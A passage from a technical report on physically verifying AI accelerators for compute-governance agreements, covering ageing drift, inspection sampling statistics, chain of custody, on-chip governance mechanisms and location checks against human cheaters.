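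Experiments on smaller hardware support this. Zhu and colleagues removed the FPGAs from their PYNQ-Z1 boards, soldered them back on and measured the boards again. The distance between a board's old and new curves was between 2.7 and 11.4, whereas the threshold for comparing different boards was about 100. *Silicon Echoes* compared a chip only with itself and found that the largest change caused by an inactive Trojan near 1.66 GHz was 26 times the largest difference between repeated measurements of the clean circuit. The test conditions were favourable, so an inspector should expect a smaller margin in a data centre.

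A replacement GPU has no earlier record, so an inspector has to judge it by the wider per-design band. If the verifier measures the replacement before it goes into service, later inspections can use the narrower band.

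## Correcting for ageing, temperature and repair

An accelerator's readings can change even if nobody has touched it. Its transistors slow down and its capacitors lose capacitance with age, and its readings also depend on temperature. An inspector comparing it with a two-year-old record has to correct for these effects, or the narrow tolerance band that a per-unit record allows will produce false alarms.

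### What wears out

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a certain level, called the threshold voltage. While the gate voltage is on, charge builds up in and around the thin insulating layer beneath the gate, and the threshold voltage rises. This effect, called bias temperature instability, happens faster at higher temperatures. Hot-carrier damage has a similar result. It occurs mostly while the transistor is switching, when a strong electric field accelerates electrons until some of them enter the insulation. According to *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023), bias temperature instability partly recovers once the voltage is off, but hot-carrier damage does not.

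The chip's wiring wears out through electromigration, in which the current pushes metal atoms along the wire and leaves gaps behind. Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, give the standard formula for the mean time to failure:

MTTF = (A / Jⁿ) × exp(Eₐ / kT)

Here J is the current density, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant and A a constant for the wire. For copper, n is 1 to 2, and the activation energy Eₐ is 0.8 to 1.2 electronvolts. With those values, running a wire at 80°C instead of 60°C shortens its life by a factor of about 5 to 11.

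Electrolytic capacitors on the board slowly dry out. Many ceramic capacitors lose a few percent of their capacitance with every tenfold increase in the time since they were last heated above about 125°C. Solder joints crack as the board repeatedly heats and cools.

| Process | Delay | Power | Impedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias temperature instability, hot-carrier damage | gates slow down | leakage falls | resistance of the die rises, capacitance falls |
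| Electromigration | signals slow down | more loss in the wires | resistance of the wiring rises |
| Capacitor wear | little direct effect | more ripple | resonances move to higher frequencies |
| Solder cracks | little effect until a joint fails | more loss in the joint | resistance and inductance rise |

Leakage falls as a chip ages, which could help an attacker hide an added circuit. The circuit would increase leakage, so the two changes could partly cancel out.

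### How fast the threshold voltage shifts

For a transistor whose gate voltage is always on, Babu and colleagues give this model of bias temperature instability:

ΔV = B × V_G^Γ × exp(−Eₐ / kT) × tⁿ

ΔV is the shift in threshold voltage, V_G the gate voltage and t the time in use. B and Γ depend on the manufacturing process. Because n is well below 1, the shift is fast at first and then slows.

If the exponent n is 0.2, the shift after five years is 5^0.2, or 1.38, times the shift after one year, so about 72% of it occurs in the first year. Babu and colleagues cite a measured exponent of 0.17, which would make the ratio 1.31 and the first-year share 76%. Hot-carrier damage has a higher exponent, from 0.3 to 0.7, so a smaller share of it occurs early. At 0.5, 45% of the five-year shift would occur in the first year.

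*Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) puts the shift at close to 50 millivolts after about ten years, by which time the transistor no longer works properly. If the shift follows a curve with an exponent of 0.2 and reaches 50 millivolts after ten years, it is 19 millivolts after a month, 32 after a year and 44 after five years.

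*Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) gives a formula for converting an increase in threshold voltage into delay. If the mobility of the charge carriers stays the same, a gate's delay is proportional to V / (V − V_th)^1.3, where V is the supply voltage and V_th the threshold voltage. Raising the threshold voltage by 10 millivolts from 0.3 volts slows the gate by 2.7% at a supply of 0.8 volts, but by 4.5% at 0.6 volts. An inspector who measures delay therefore has to use the same supply voltage as the certifier did.

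Drift is fastest early on, which is a good reason to make the reference record after a period of use. With an exponent of 0.2, an accelerator certified when new drifts by 1.15 times its first-year shift over the next two years. If it is certified at one year old instead, it drifts by only 0.25 times the first-year shift over the next two years. Even one month of use before certification helps, because about 61% of the first year's shift occurs in the first month.

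Waiting also gives the owner time to alter the accelerator before the record exists. The certifier could measure the accelerator at the factory, seal it, and measure it again after a few months. Alternatively, the manufacturer could run each unit hot for some days before certification, so that part of the early drift happens beforehand.

### Drift measured in service

Some of the best field data come from *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024), which studied 298 FPGAs at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany. The 40-nanometre chips had been in service for seven years. During two maintenance shutdowns six months apart, the team loaded each chip with 100 ring oscillators, which run more slowly as their gates age. The median oscillator slowed by 0.0496% between the shutdowns. In a second experiment, the researchers took readings every two hours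 for 280 days while the chips were working, and found a median slowdown of 0.064%.

A new chip would probably drift much more. If the slowdown followed a power law with an exponent of 0.2, a chip that slowed by 0.05% in the half-year after its seventh birthday would have slowed by about 2.4% in its first year.

Between the two shutdowns, technicians replaced one board with a board from another facility. The median frequency at that position fell by 11.24%, more than 200 times the normal drift. Lanzieri and colleagues score each board by how far its drift is from the median for all boards, relative to the typical spread, and usually treat scores beyond ±3.5 as outliers. The replacement scored −1,072. That score implies that a board would count as an outlier if its drift differed from the median by only about 0.04 percentage points. One board was also a clear outlier in the routine comparison,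 so an outlier score does not prove that a board was swapped.

The evidence on how ageing affects impedance comes from *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, which measured 12 genuine boards with one type of microcontroller and 10 with another, then artificially aged one chip of each type by running it at 5.5 volts instead of 3.3 for 216 hours. Afterwards, the measurements for both chips were more than three standard deviations from the genuine average, at roughly 60 to 120 MHz for one and 70 to 130 MHz for the other. But 5.5 volts is a severe test, and the experiment does not show how many years of normal use would have the same effect.

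None of these studies followed data-centre GPUs. The closest case may be IBM's z196 server processor, which has a built-in monitor for bias temperature instability. Lanzieri and colleagues cite data from four such systems over 500 days that show a noticeable slowdown and an effect from the environment. Any allowance for ageing on a GPU is partly a guess until someone repeats the same locked-clock power test and impedance sweep on a few dozen units for several years.

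### Temperature and rest

Temperature can change a reading more than years of ageing can. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a board that is 10 degrees warmer than it was at certification has about 4% more resistance in its copper planes. This increase is nearly as large as the 4.2% band in the earlier example of a per-unit record. Transistors also leak more current when they are hot.

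The easiest way to correct for temperature is to measure at the original temperature. For impedance, the inspector can switch the machine off and wait for it to cool. The microcontroller team waited an hour after the ageing test before measuring. The chip has to be running to produce power traces, so for those the inspector would need to control the temperature and flow of the coolant.

If that is impractical, the certifier can measure each design at several temperatures and interpolate. Suppose a path has a resistance of 200 micro-ohms at 30°C and 208 at 40°C. At 35°C, the inspector should expect about 204. The inspector should bring their own thermometer, because a prover who misreported the temperature by 10 degrees could hide a 4% change.

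Lanzieri and colleagues also recorded temperatures, voltages and currents, but their forecasts of long-term drift became less accurate when they included these readings. They had already smoothed the data over weeks, which removed most of the short-term effects. A sensor built into an accelerator could also smooth its data over weeks, but an inspector who visits for an afternoon has to correct for the conditions that day.

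Transistors partly recover from bias temperature instability as some of the trapped charge escapes within hours, so a reading taken straight after a long training run may differ from one taken the next morning. The certifier should record how long the accelerator had been idle before the reading, and the inspector should leave it idle for the same time before taking another.

### Three ways to allow for ageing

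The simplest correction is to widen the band of accepted readings. If ageing could lower a reading by up to 4%, the inspector can move the lower limit from −4.2% to −8.2%. But the wider band also applies to units that have hardly aged, so an alteration that lowered such a unit's reading by 6% would probably go undetected.

A predicted drift curve instead moves the centre of the band to the value expected for the accelerator's age. In the earlier example, the old and new readings each have a standard deviation of 1%. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5%, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 1² + 0.5²), or 1.5%, and the band extends 4.5% either side of the prediction, which is only slightly wider than without ageing.

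An accurate curve is hard to get. Lanzieri and colleagues forecast an oscillator's frequency 60 days ahead with an error of about 0.002%, compared with a median drift of about 0.014% over the same period. But they tested the forecasts on data from a single oscillator, and an inspector may need to predict two years ahead. They also cite a study of 16-nanometre FPGAs in which prediction errors were around 10%.

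A manufacturer could also simulate the curve. *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies* (2026), a study of future transistor types whose test designs include an AI accelerator, shows how. The chip's simulated power use determines its maximum temperature, which is used to calculate a ten-year shift in threshold voltage. The study then uses this shift to recalculate the delays of the chip's standard cells and analyses the whole design again. This method is useful for choosing safety margins, but a curve based on the maximum temperature would overestimate ageing in a well-cooled unit.

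Ageing also depends on use. In Babu and colleagues' model, a transistor that is on half the time shifts about 78% as much as one that is always on, and one that is on a tenth of the time shifts about 45% as much. Different parts of a chip also age at different rates. Lanzieri and colleagues found the most wear near the circuits that communicate with memory and near the busiest computing logic. *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (Grinshpun, Ramadan and Gabbay, 2026) found in simulations of 16-nanometre circuits that realistic temperature differences across a chip can age its transistors unevenly enough to cause timing errors. A single curve for the whole GPU would not capture these differences, and a more detailed one would need a log of the GPU's use, which the owner might falsify.

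The inspector could do without a log by comparing each accelerator's drift with the median for similar units in the same data centre, much as Lanzieri and colleagues did to find outliers. This works if only a few units are altered. If the owner altered more than half of them in the same way, the median would shift and the untouched units would look suspicious.

The third correction uses the readings from each accepted inspection as the baseline for the next. It needs no model of ageing, and the band can stay narrow because the inspector must allow for only one interval of drift. But it lets an attacker make a large change in small steps. Suppose the owner removes a few capacitors before each annual inspection, so that the power supply reveals more about the keys the chip is processing. If each removal raises a reading by 2%, the reading will usually stay within a 4.2% band. After five inspections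 the total change is 1.02⁵ − 1, or 10.4%, and after ten it is 21.9%.

An inspector who still had the original record would probably notice at the third inspection, when the total reached 6.1%. The verifier should therefore keep every record and make two comparisons at each visit. Comparing the accelerator with its latest accepted readings, using a narrow band, helps detect a sudden change. Comparing it with the original record, after correcting for predicted drift, can reveal many small changes.

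Drift from ageing also slows over time. With an exponent of 0.2, the second year adds 15% of the first year's shift, the third adds 10%, the fourth 7% and the fifth 6%. A reading that moves by 2% every year does not fit this pattern. An attacker could imitate this pattern by making smaller and smaller changes, but that would limit the total change.

### Updating the record after a repair

On the small boards that Zhu and colleagues tested, resoldering a part moved the impedance curves by far less than the alarm threshold. However, that threshold was used to tell different boards apart, and a narrower band for each unit might flag the same repair. Heating can also restore some of the capacitance that nearby ceramic capacitors have lost, so parts that nobody replaced may give different readings.

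Zhu and colleagues point out that an attacker could take off a memory chip, reprogram it and put it back. Because their method tolerates resoldering, it is not designed to detect this, and they rely on a software check instead. For an accelerator, attestation would have to provide that check.

The verifier should inspect an accelerator before an authorised replacement, because a new record made only after the repair would also include any earlier alteration. A broken accelerator may be unable to run the test program needed for a power trace, but the inspector can still photograph its board and measure its impedance with the power off.

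After the repair, the verifier checks the new part's identity, repeats the measurements and judges whether the replacement explains the difference. The replacement should mostly affect curves measured near it, as the different transistor did on the desktop motherboards. If a new regulator changed curves at the far end of an accelerator's board, the inspector would want an explanation. If no unit with the new part is available for comparison, the manufacturer could simulate the expected curve from the design files, as Safa and colleagues did for their own board.

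The signed entry for the repair should list the part, the technician, the reason, and the measurements taken before and after. Inspectors later compare the repaired area with the new entry and everything else with the original.

The record should also list the new part's age separately, because a new GPU on a three-year-old board will drift quickly while the board hardly changes. A second measurement after a few months would provide a steadier baseline.

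### Using ageing as evidence

Ageing can also reveal that a supposedly new part is used. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) notes that the threshold voltage shifts most in the first couple of months under stress and then levels off. Even a few months of use should therefore slow a chip noticeably, but telling a two-year-old chip from a three-year-old one is harder. An inspector could use this slowdown to check whether a replacement GPU came from the factory or from another machine, unless manufacturing variation hid the difference.

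Ageing can help expose hardware Trojans too. A Trojan's extra gates slow the signals they are connected to, but usually by too little to cause errors. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (Surabhi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) simulated encryption circuits with aged transistors and a clock too fast for them, so some signals arrived late and produced wrong bits in the output. The study trained a classifier on the pattern of wrong bits from a clean circuit to recognise the different pattern caused by a Trojan.

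In tests, all of them simulations of 45-nanometre circuits, the classifier was more than 99% accurate, and the method could detect a Trojan occupying 0.22% of the circuit, even if it was inactive. Ageing alone changed the output too little to reveal the Trojans, and with overclocking alone the classifier missed at least half of them. The method doesn't need a genuine chip for comparison because a simulation provides the clean pattern.

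An inspector can use the effects of ageing without waiting years for them. If a chip runs at a high voltage and then drops suddenly to a low one, the damage from the high voltage has no time to recover, and it slows the gates more at the low voltage. Sarmadi and colleagues call this short-term ageing, and report that it has detected Trojans in 14-nanometre designs with more than 95% accuracy. To use it on a GPU, an inspector would need control of the clock and voltage beyond their normal limits, and a gate-level model of the chip to simulate the pattern expected without a Trojan. Probably only the manufacturer has both the control and the model.

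Detailed measurements of ageing could also expose the operator's secrets. *Pentimento* (2023) shows that a wire's delay in a cloud FPGA changes differently depending on whether the wire has held a 0 or a 1, and that such wires can carry encryption keys or AI model weights. An inspector who could measure individual paths on an accelerator might learn something about the data it had processed. The parties could agree to record only averages over large areas of the chip, which should be enough to track drift but would make a small Trojan harder to find.

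## Choosing how many accelerators to inspect

An inspector can use a tolerance band and a correction for ageing to judge whether one accelerator still contains its certified components. A verifier responsible for 100,000 accelerators can examine only some of them, so it needs to know how much it can infer about the rest if those all pass.

Suppose a fraction p of the accelerators is altered. An accelerator picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n random picks are all genuine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one altered unit is therefore:

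P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the accelerators are altered, 299 inspections give a 95% chance of finding one. This assumes that an inspection never misses. If it detects an altered unit only with probability d, each pick reveals an alteration with probability pd, and the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

With d at 0.8, the verifier needs 373 inspections.

| Altered fraction | Inspections for 95%, d = 1 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.5 |
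|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

When the altered fraction is small, the number of inspections needed is close to 3 divided by pd. This number does not depend on fleet size, so 373 inspections work as well for a million accelerators as for 100,000. But if all 373 units pass, the verifier can be 95% confident only that less than about 1% of the fleet is altered, which could still mean several hundred accelerators in a fleet of 100,000.

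The verifier should start with the number of altered units that would matter. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) divides the number of chips needed for a serious violation by the total number of chips to get this fraction, p. If hiding a training run would take 1,000 accelerators with disconnected usage meters, p is 1% in a fleet of 100,000. Random sampling hardly helps if the concern is a single machine that holds a valuable key, because a random sample of 373 from that fleet would include the machine only 0.37% of the time.

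Estimating d is harder because it depends on the alteration. An impedance test might detect most extra chips on a network module but almost no cut wires inside a GPU. If d were 0.01, the verifier would need about 30,000 inspections instead of 373. None of the experiments described so far measured d for a data-centre accelerator. To measure it, the verifier could alter some accelerators and mix them with genuine ones without telling the inspectors which are which. If the inspectors detected all 14 of 14 altered accelerators, d would be at least 0.8 at 95% confidence, but only for that kind of alteration.

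Destructive teardown should have a higher d, but few verifiers could afford hundreds of teardowns. If 1% of the units are altered, ten teardowns have only a 9.6% chance of finding an altered unit, even if teardown never misses an alteration. That chance reaches 95% only when about 26% of the units are altered.

### Small fleets and whole racks

Inspectors do not examine the same accelerator twice, so each genuine unit they rule out makes the next pick slightly more likely to be an altered one. The formula above ignores this. With D altered units among N, the exact chance that n perfect inspections miss all of them is a product of n fractions:

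(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

The hypergeometric distribution accounts for sampling without replacement, which the simple formula ignores. If 1,000 of 100,000 units are altered, the hypergeometric calculation reduces the required sample only from 299 to 298. If five of 500 are altered, also 1%, the sample falls from 299 to 225. If one GPU in a rack of 72 is altered, the inspector needs to check 69, whereas the simple formula gives 215, about three times as many GPUs as the rack contains.

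Nuclear weapons laboratories have faced the same problem. Darby found in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits For Reliability* that one technique used at Sandia National Laboratories gave samples that were too small, which mattered for small stockpiles but not large ones. Vets testing a herd for disease also have to allow for a test that misses some cases. Ausvet's calculator, *Sample size for demonstration of freedom (detection of disease)*, corrects for both small populations and missed cases. If a check has an 80% chance of detecting an altered unit (d = 0.8), the sample for five altered units among 500 rises to about 280. For the rack with one altered GPU, no sample is large enough, since even checking all 72 gives only an 80% chance of finding it.

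These figures also apply only if inspectors pick accelerators individually. Checking whole racks is more convenient, but an owner might have altered GPUs in only a few racks. If every GPU in 1% of the racks were altered and none elsewhere, an inspector who checked all 288 GPUs in four random racks would have a 3.9% chance of finding an altered one. Picking 288 GPUs individually across the data centre would give a 94% chance.

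### Keeping the prover out of the selection

If the prover can choose or predict which units the inspector will examine, it can present unmodified ones, and even thousands of passed inspections prove nothing about the rest. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for monitoring large AI training runs in which the verifier randomly picks chips the prover owns and requests them by serial number. The inspector first checks the serial number to confirm that the prover has presented the right chip and has not secretly sold it.

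The owner has to submit its inventory before it knows which units the verifier will inspect. This would prevent it from claiming, after the draw, that a chosen unit had gone for repair the day before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, does something similar at fuel factories. Operators regularly declare their operating data, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to check it. The verifier should treat any unit the owner cannot produce as a failure until somebody has inspected it. Otherwise the owner could keep 2% of the fleet permanently "in repair", including all the altered units.

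An owner could also leave altered accelerators off the inventory. To catch this, Baker proposes that inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, pick some of them, and check that their identifiers are on the inventory.

The prover may also distrust the selection of accelerators, because a verifier could claim it was random but choose machines that hold secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a design for devices that monitor a data centre's traffic, uses coin-flip protocols where the two sides need a random number. In a simple version, each side picks a long secret number and gives the other its hash. They then reveal the numbers and use the sum to select the accelerators. Neither side can control the sum, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. The agreement would have to treat a refusal to reveal a number as a failed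 inspection.

A verifier may also want to examine units that look suspicious, such as those with many recent repairs. That is sensible, but the formulas apply only to the units picked at random.

### From quick checks to teardown

Several hundred inspections will produce some false alarms. At a rate of 1%, about four of 373 genuine units would fail. A practical scheme therefore starts with an inexpensive check of many units and uses slower methods only on those that fail.

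In a hypothetical example, the verifier picks 2,000 accelerators from a large fleet in which 1% have an extra chip on the board, so the sample contains about 20 altered units.

| Stage | Units examined | Altered units that fail | Genuine units that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identity and one quick impedance measurement | 2,000 | 16 | 20 |
| Repeat measurement | 36 | 15 | 10 |
| X-ray of the suspect area | 25 | 14 | 0 or 1 |
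| Teardown | 2 or 3 | all, if the X-ray was right | none |

The repeat measurement removes only half of the false alarms in this example, because a genuine accelerator with an unusual capacitor fails again. The X-ray removes a much larger share because its errors have different causes. An unusual capacitance value does not make a chip appear in the image. If the X-ray wrongly flags 5% of genuine units, independently of the electrical test, it removes all but 5% of the remaining false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate is then 1% × 50% × 5%, or 0.025%.

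Requiring a unit to fail every stage also lets more altered units through. The detection rates in the example are 80%, 95% and 90%, which multiply to about 68%. Lowering d from 0.8 to 0.68 raises the number of random picks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered unit from 373 to about 440. This adds little work, because the extra picks need only the quick check.

If the quick check cannot detect a cut wire, however, it will not flag a unit with one for the later stages. The verifier should therefore also dismantle a few units that passed. If 1% of units are altered and the quick check detects the alteration 1% of the time, 300 quick checks have a 3% chance of finding an altered unit. Even ten good teardowns would be more likely to find one. A teardown might miss a cut wire, though, because imaging a whole GPU takes a long time.

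Nuclear inspectors already combine methods in this way. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training presentation, covers three types of measurement and how to use several methods in one sampling plan.

### A prover who cannot afford to be caught

The May 2026 proposal from MIRI's technical governance team has similar levels of inspection, starting with outside checks of most of a data centre's pods (groups of racks), then opening servers, X-rays and a few complete teardowns. MIRI uses the simple formula, which assumes perfect inspections.

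The proposal assumes that the prover wants to stay in the agreement and will cheat only if it expects to remain undetected. Such a prover loses if inspectors catch it once, whereas a hacker attacking an ordinary company can fail many times and still win. According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper MIRI released in June 2026, deterrence requires that the chance of detection multiplied by the prover's loss if caught exceed its expected gain from cheating.

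Small samples look more useful under that rule. Ten perfect teardowns, which have a 9.6% chance of detecting the cheating, would deter a prover that would lose more than about ten times as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating. If the verifier repeated them every quarter and the alterations stayed in place, the chance of detection over a year would be 33%, and the loss would have to be only about three times the gain.

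The argument is weaker if the prover can pass off an alteration as a malfunction. Cankaya recognizes this problem, but also notes that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation. The paper proposes identifying typical false positives in advance and agreeing on disclosure and investigation steps that end in a finding of either error or malice.

MIRI estimates that each inspection of a ten-rack sample would disassemble or destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. At its assumed price of $4 million a rack, ten racks cost $40 million. By comparison, its highest estimate for the materials to shield and monitor a group of eight racks is about $150,000.

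Inspecting ten whole racks would also be a poor use of the money. If the owner has altered every GPU in 1% of the racks, the chance of picking an altered rack is 9.6%, and the inspection sacrifices 720 GPUs. Each rack holds 18 trays of four GPUs, so taking one tray from each of 180 racks would sacrifice the same number of GPUs and raise the chance to 84%.

### Finding backdoors in the chips themselves

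*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, covers the harder case in which the verifier trusts neither the chip's designer nor its manufacturer. It lists two ways to check a large supply of chips for hardware backdoors, which are hidden features that let someone bypass a chip's protections. Inspectors can oversee manufacturing, or a laboratory can dismantle a random sample. The two methods can be combined, and the paper describes both as technically ambitious.

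The laboratory would image each chip layer by layer and compare the images with the layout the designer disclosed. It would then work out the circuit from the layout and check it against the designer's list of components and connections. Rerunning the design software could replace this second check, but that can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design, and the software may not produce the same layout twice. Even a perfect match shows only that the chip follows its design, so somebody must also search the design for backdoors.

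A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so inspecting every layer is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the work among many copies of the chip, each stripped down to a different layer, and using microscopes with many electron beams. The laboratory could also scan only the most important part, such as the module that stores the keys. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for an NVIDIA H100, so 100 copies would cost $3 million, not including laboratory work.

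Using a different copy for each layer works well for finding a backdoor in the foundry's masks. Every chip contains the backdoor, so p is 1, and one complete set of layers is enough if the laboratory can recognise it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* likewise has inspectors evaluate the design and compare only a small number of randomly selected chips with it. Using different copies is bad at finding a wire that an owner cut in one accelerator, because the laboratory would have only about a 1% chance of examining the damaged layer of that chip.

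Cankaya is more pessimistic and would never trust a chip made by the other side, even after inspection. Cankaya cites Trojans that researchers created by changing the doping, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts. These add no gates and leave the layout unchanged, so they are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that removing layers from selected parts of a chip might reveal Trojans made of added analogue circuitry, but those Trojans change the layout, unlike the doping Trojans. Neither paper reports a trial on an AI accelerator. If d is close to zero, a larger sample does not help, and overseeing the factory looks like the better option.

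### Instruments, custody and downtime

The agreement has to specify whether inspectors use their own instruments or the prover's. IAEA inspectors have the right to check that measuring equipment works and is calibrated correctly, and accelerator inspectors would need the same right if they used the prover's equipment. Bringing their own would be safer for the verifier, but the prover might suspect that it contained a hidden recorder. For permanent monitoring devices, Baker and colleagues propose using simple designs that both sides have examined and taking apart a random sample. Inspectors could do much the same by bringing several identical instruments and letting the prover choose one to dismantle. Measuring a sealed test board of known impedance at the start and end of each visit would show whether the instrument had drifted.

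Units that leave the site need protection against tampering by either side, because the prover could swap out an altered accelerator on the way to the laboratory and the verifier could plant a chip in a clean one. Before a unit leaves, the two sides should photograph and measure it together, and each should put its own unique seal on the container. They should repeat the measurements on arrival and finish any X-rays before the teardown, which destroys the evidence. Shavit suggests a neutral site for owners who do not want inspectors in their data centres, and notes that the owner can remove storage drives before transport. Inspectors would have to check those drives separately.

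If inspectors enter, the prover's staff can accompany them throughout, as happens in nuclear arms control. IAEA agreements also provide for managed access, which lets a state protect sensitive information during inspections.

Labour may cost less than the hardware. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so one inspector could check 373 in less than five months. But that estimate covers reading a chip's serial number and logs and looking for tampering. Removing a cooling plate and measuring dozens of impedance curves would take longer.

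Lost computing time also looks manageable. For a rough calculation, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 0.1% of its annual capacity to 373 inspections. Inspecting during planned maintenance would reduce the loss further, but the owner would then know when the inspectors were coming.

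## What compute governance could do with these checks

Different rules depend on different parts of the machine, so an inspector rarely has to verify every part. Some proposals rely on a few circuits inside the GPU, others rely on a network card or an enclosure, and one group does not require the accelerator to be trusted at all.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by purpose and rates how ready each one is, from deployable today to speculative. The ratings come from Ansari's reading of published work, not from tests or a survey of experts.

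### Rules that the accelerator enforces itself

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but regulators rely on the developers' own figures. A meter on each accelerator could provide an independent count. The count is reliable only if nobody has altered the counter, its connection to the arithmetic circuits, the firmware that reads it or the key that signs the total. Swapping a voltage regulator or memory stack would not normally affect the count.

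NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Using them would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware can access the counters and engineers designed them for debugging. Attestation is therefore the most useful check on counters like these, although it would not detect a cut wire.

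A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) uses a guarantee processor, a separate, enclosed checking chip that all of the accelerator's data must pass through. The processor would encrypt and sign this data, count operations, record hashes of the training data and show the conditions under which a model runs. Its records could also help prove that an accelerator did not do more than a certain amount of undeclared work. For example, if an accelerator can do 100 units of work in a month and the records account for 98, at most two were available for undeclared work.

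An inspector therefore has to check this processor, its enclosure and any path around them, rather than the GPU's internal wiring. A single processor is easier to protect than circuits scattered across a die, but an attacker who compromises it can bypass every rule it enforces. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor reduces performance.

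According to Ansari, the designers of FlexHEG now think that fully automatic compliance checking on the device probably isn't feasible, partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty. They suggest instead that an operating licence could require approval from all or most of a group of governments. They are confident that some version would work, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules.

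Embedded off-switches spread enforcement across the chip. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of logic the chip needs. Each block has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. To renew it, the block generates a random number, and the licensing authority returns a signed licence tied to that number. The block checks the signature using a public key that the manufacturer wired into the chip. If the allowance runs out, the block stops its piece of logic and the chip no longer works.

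Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against voltage glitches and side-channel attacks.

An attacker who bypassed the blocks one at a time would need about a week per chip, even at one minute per block. But a disturbance on a shared power supply might affect many blocks at once, so an inspector would have good reason to examine the voltage regulators and look for added circuits around them. No one has tested a manufactured version of either the off-switches or the guarantee processor against physical attack.

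### Checking where an accelerator is

Smugglers get around export controls on accelerators by importing GPUs legally into a third country, relabelling them and sending them on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald as saying that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

A location check uses the GPU's ability to prove its identity. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends a challenge to the GPU, which signs a reply with its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the GPU must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the GPU seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

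Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, so it works on a data-centre accelerator, unlike most techniques an inspector might use. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years.

The method depends on the secret key staying inside the GPU. If the owner extracts the key and copies it to a computer in Malaysia, that computer can keep answering after the owner ships the GPU to China. Changes to the regulators, memory or network card do not affect the result, so measuring dozens of impedance curves would not help. An inspector would do better to visit, find the GPU with the right serial number and check that nobody has opened its package.

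### Limits agreed between states

Two rival states might agree to limit the size of their AI clusters. One proposal allows fast communication only within an approved group of accelerators and restricts traffic beyond it, for example to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The parts to check would be the GPU's link circuits, the switch chips and the network cards. Nobody yet makes accelerators with such a limit built in.

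The limit might not serve its purpose even if every network card is genuine. Companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can work for the largest models, but if they can, the agreement would fail even if inspectors verified every card.

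A treaty could instead limit total training computation, which would require reliable meters and some way to catch undeclared work. Ansari finds that the mechanisms such a treaty most needs are the least mature. On-chip metering, FlexHEG, off-switches and proof of training all still need research. In proof of training, a developer saves snapshots of a model so that a verifier can rerun parts of its training. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and early 2034.

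The delay matters because governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari guesses that this leverage will have eroded by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one.

Physical inspection is an exception to this finding. Ansari rates it as deployable now and counts it among the core mechanisms for a treaty, but that rating is for sending people into data centres to look around and count machines. Comparing an accelerator with a physical reference record is a much less developed skill. Ansari also describes a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes hardware verification and destructive testing of samples, and its developers considered that level not yet feasible.

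### Matching the checks to the attacker

How much checking is enough depends on who might cheat. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary.

Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties would mostly attack the software. They might modify firmware, look for a flaw in the licence check or disguise one kind of work as another. Signed firmware and attestation deal with much of this, and high-end accelerators already have both in some form. A verifier worried only about such companies probably needs few physical measurements.

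Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware if local authorities leave them alone. Commercial equipment can extract keys from a poorly protected circuit or disturb the voltage while a chip checks a licence. Attestation is weak evidence once a key has leaked, so the verifier would also want seals, enclosures and random inspections.

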